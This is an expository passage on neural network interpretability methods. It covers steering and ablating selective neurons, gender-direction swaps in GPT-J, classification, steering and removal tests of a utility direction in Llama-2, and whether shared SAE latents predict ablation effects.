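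Steering has the opposite problem, because a strong enough push can produce effects that never occur naturally. Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, multiplied the activation of a "sailboat" neuron in CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same vector space. For one image, doubling the activation changed the length of the model's final image vector by about 0.1 times its original value. Multiplying the activation by 10 changed the length by 1.9 times that value, and multiplying it by 100 changed the length by almost 36 times. The last result shows how the later layers respond to an extreme input, but little about how the neuron affects ordinary photographs. Steering is more informative when the push stays within the range seen on real inputs and is compared with an equally long push in a random direction.

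### The debate over selective units

Morcos and colleagues started a debate in 2018 about whether highly selective units are important to a network. They set one unit at a time to zero in three image classifiers and compared the rise in error with the unit's selectivity (CCMAS). In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers and was absent in the later ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units might be misleading, though they had tested selectivity only for whole classes, not simpler features.

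Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that damage to particular classes is hard to see in overall accuracy. They removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

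These results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues. An average fall of 0.2 points over 365 classes is a net loss of about 73 points, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of them. An average could also hide the effect of removing a coffee unit. If 1% of texts are about coffee, removing a unit that doubles the model's error on those texts would raise its average error by only about 1%.

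Judging a unit by the worst-hit of 365 classes will always make it look important, even if removing it only adds noise. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared units with random directions in the same layer, and found that removing a random direction did less damage to its worst-hit class. They also used units' selectivity scores to predict which class each unit's removal would harm most. On networks left out of the training data, the predictions were right 38% of the time, against about 0.3% for random guessing. Selectivity helps to predict a unit's role, but the class a unit prefers is often not the one its removal harms most.

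They also removed units in groups, choosing at each step the unit whose removal most lowered accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by over 40. Removing the same number of random units had a negligible effect. This shows that accuracy on a class can depend heavily on a few units, though it doesn't show that they could have found those units with a selectivity score.

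Removing a unit from a finished network can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α discourages selective units, and a positive α encourages them. In ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, α = −1 reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Accuracy was still about the same as in the original network when selectivity was reduced to 0.12. In a second network, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. Every positive α tested on ResNet18 lowered accuracy, which fell to about 25% at α = 5.

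A network could pass this test by moving the selectivity from single units to directions that combine several units. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective directions to check for this. The selectivity of the directions they found also fell as they discouraged selective units, so the network had not moved all of it. But these directions were always more selective than single units, and in the last two convolutional layers their selectivity hardly changed. The experiment is good evidence that image classifiers can work without highly selective units in most layers, but much weaker evidence that they can work without selective directions near the output.

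Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, measured class selectivity in ResNet-50, a larger network than ResNet18, throughout its training on ImageNet. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply in the first few epochs (passes through the training data), then fell. Suppressing it from the start significantly lowered accuracy, but suppressing it from the fifth epoch made little difference. This suggests that selective units can help a network learn even if it hardly needs them later. In ResNet18, however, suppressing selectivity throughout training improved accuracy, so the effect may depend on the network or the data.

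Ranadive and colleagues also found that the effect of removing units depended on their layer. In the early and middle layers, removing random units was always more harmful than removing the most selective ones, but in the last group of layers, removing the selective ones was more harmful.

Evidence from language networks is also mixed. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos cite one study in which removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones, and another in which removing a well-known "sentiment neuron" had no clear effect on performance.

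Interventions on units with near-perfect selectivity can have widely varying effects. Bocini tested ten CLIP neurons with selectivity scores of 0.999 or 1.000. He set each neuron to zero, then doubled it, and measured how far the image vector moved on average. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average movement ranged from 0.08 for a "mushroom" neuron to 0.31 for a "fashion model" neuron. Because he chose only highly selective neurons, the study can't show whether selective neurons matter more than others. It also doesn't measure whether the vector moved away from mushrooms or fashion models.

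### Swapping gender between paired sentences

Fabien, a researcher at the AI auditing organisation SaferAI, used component swapping to test directions for gender in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. The test uses pairs such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". It replaces the component along the direction in the "his" sentence's activations with the same component from the "her" sentence. If the direction carries all the gender information the model uses, the output should match the output for the "her" sentence.

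The success rate measures how close the output comes, using the probability of a chosen word such as "pink":

success rate = (log p_mixed − log p_his) / (log p_her − log p_his)

Suppose "pink" has a probability of 10% after the "her" sentence and 0.1% after the "his" sentence. If the swap raises the "his" probability to 1%, the success rate is 50%, because 1% is halfway between 0.1% and 10% on a logarithmic scale. A swap with no effect scores 0%, and one that reproduces the "her" probability scores 100%. Fabien clipped the rate to this range, so a swap that raised the probability to 30% would also score 100%.

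Directions from ordinary linear classifiers did almost as badly as the difference between the model's output vectors for "she" and "he". RLACE, a method that looks for a direction whose removal prevents linear classifiers from detecting gender, did much better. Fabien also used gradient descent to find the direction that made swaps work best, and this did slightly better than RLACE. The optimised direction was trained on simple English sentences, such as "She took" followed by "her", but it also worked on harder sentences and on French ones. The method worked poorly for left-wing and right-wing politics, for which Fabien had written only a third as many examples.

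When paired sentences differ in more than the concept being tested, as most do, the success rate is a lower bound on how well the direction captures that concept. For example, "The actress thanked her" and "The boxer thanked his" differ in occupation as well as gender. Swapping the gender component leaves the occupation unchanged, so the output may not match even if the direction captures gender perfectly.

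A high success rate doesn't show that the direction carries only gender. If it also carried age, the test wouldn't detect it, because the two sentences in a pair don't differ in age. Even swapping the entire activation vector would score 100%. Fabien therefore also tested the gender direction on pairs about politics and facts, where it should have little effect.

A swap can even succeed along a direction that the model never normally uses. Suppose three neurons have activations of (2, 0, 1) on "her" sentences and (0, 0, 0) on "his" sentences. Later layers add only neurons 2 and 3, so their result is normally 1 for "her" and 0 for "his". Neuron 2 is always zero on real text, so only neuron 3 normally affects the result. Swapping along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines neurons 1 and 2 equally, turns the "his" vector into (1, 1, 0). The result is then 1, the same as for "her", and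 the swap scores 100% without changing neuron 3.

This happens because neuron 1 carries gender and neuron 2 can affect the output, but neither does both. Swapping either one alone would change nothing, which would expose the problem. Optimising a direction for successful swaps makes such false successes more likely. In experiments on the Pythia language models, a similar optimisation method could make the models produce arbitrary pairings of inputs and outputs. Correcting for this reduced its advantage over simpler methods.

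Fabien later became less enthusiastic about the optimised directions because they worked much less well on web text whose names and pronouns had been swapped automatically, and because removing the gender direction did not consistently reduce gender bias on standard tests.

### One direction, three different scores

A direction can do well on one test and badly on another. In 2023, researchers searched Meta's language model Llama-2-7b-chat for a "utility" direction, one that tracks how pleasant a situation is. They used pairs of short descriptions in which one situation was more pleasant than the other. For example, visiting a pet store without a mask is better than visiting a nursing home without one. They found directions using several methods and tested how well each direction worked for classification, steering and removal.

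The researchers classified each pair by checking which description had the higher projection. In the later layers, logistic regression was right on about 83% of pairs. The difference between the model's activations for "Love" and "Hate" was right on about 78%, without any training examples. Random directions averaged about 60%. The researchers had flipped directions where necessary to point towards higher utility, so a random direction that would have scored 40% counted as 60%. With about 4,800 test pairs, flipping could add only about half a point to the average for directions with no information about utility. Many directions in the layer therefore carry a little information about utility, and 60% is a better baseline than 50%.

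To test steering, the researchers added each direction to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model continued 500 unfinished descriptions. A separate model judged which version sounded more positive. Most of the directions worked, especially in the middle layers, but the one found by logistic regression did much worse than the others in the later layers. The researchers suggest that logistic regression had relied on patterns that help classify the descriptions but have little effect on the output.

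To test removal, they ablated each direction and trained a new classifier on what was left. If the direction had contained all the information about utility, the new classifier would have been no better than chance. Removing the logistic regression or "Love" minus "Hate" direction made no visible difference to the new classifier's accuracy, but removing the difference-in-means direction lowered it much more.

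The earlier example of two correlated neurons helps explain why the best classifier can do so badly here. The difference in means was (1, 0), and the best classifier's weights were proportional to (1, −0.9). That classifier is right about 87% of the time if coffee texts and other texts are equally common and the noise follows a bell curve. If we remove its direction, a new classifier can still get about 60%, because the two groups' averages still differ. If we remove the difference in means instead, only neuron 2 is left. Its average is the same for both groups, so a linear classifier can do no better than 50%. In a layer with thousands of neurons, far more information can survive the removal of one classifier's direction.

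The removal test measures whether a new classifier can still find the information after the researchers remove a direction. They took successful removal as evidence that the direction is necessary for the model's understanding of utility, but only the steering test, out of the three, measured an effect on the model's own output. To test necessity, they would also have had to run the rest of the model after the removal and check its answers about pleasant and unpleasant situations.

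### Agreement between latents and the effect of removing them

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that cosine similarity and the Jaccard index were weak predictors of the effect of an intervention. The study tested whether a language model uses the same SAE latents when it answers a question directly as when it first writes out its reasoning. It covered five models and four sets of questions, and included only questions to which the model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning.

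For each layer, the researchers recorded which latents were active at the point where the model gives its answer. They calculated the cosine similarity between the two lists of latent activations and the Jaccard index of the two sets of active latents. They then removed the shared latents from the direct run and measured how much the probability of the model's answer dropped.

The table gives the results for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, averaged over layers. The first two columns show the rank correlation across questions between each measure of agreement and the drop in probability. The other columns show the average drop after removing shared latents or a control group.

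| Model | Cosine and drop | Jaccard and drop | Shared latents removed | Random unshared latents removed | Strongest latents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.94 |

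The correlations were just as weak on the other question sets. Across all the sets, a question with an above-median cosine had a 54% chance of an above-median drop, compared with 50% by chance. High agreement between two sets of activations is therefore poor evidence about how much the answer depends on what they share.

The correlations are weak partly because the drops fall in a narrow range. For Qwen3 8B on ARC-Easy, the median drop was 1.00, so removing the shared latents almost completely eliminated the answer on at least half of the questions. When most drops are nearly the same, no measure can correlate strongly with them.

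Wang and colleagues describe the effects of removing unshared latents as close to zero, but in Llama the drop was more than half of that from removing shared latents. On ARC-Easy, Llama had an average of 13.5 shared latents and only 5.2 others active in the direct run, so there were usually too few unshared latents to remove an equal number. Per latent, removing unshared latents had at least as large an effect as removing shared ones.

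Another control was meant to match the total size of the change instead of the number of latents. This is difficult when the cosine is high. With a cosine of 0.89, Llama's median on these questions, the shared latents must account for at least 0.89², or 79%, of the sum of squared activations in the direct run. If the latents' directions are roughly perpendicular, removing all the other latents would change the activation vector by only about half as much as removing the shared ones.

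Removing the same number of the strongest latents had almost the same effect as removing the shared ones. The shared latents may therefore matter because they are strong, not because the model uses them when it writes out its reasoning. Some are also shared on almost every question. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, removing all of Llama's shared latents lowered the answer's probability by 0.20, but the drop was only 0.06 when the researchers kept the latents shared on more than 90% of questions. Keeping such latents made no difference for the two Qwen models.
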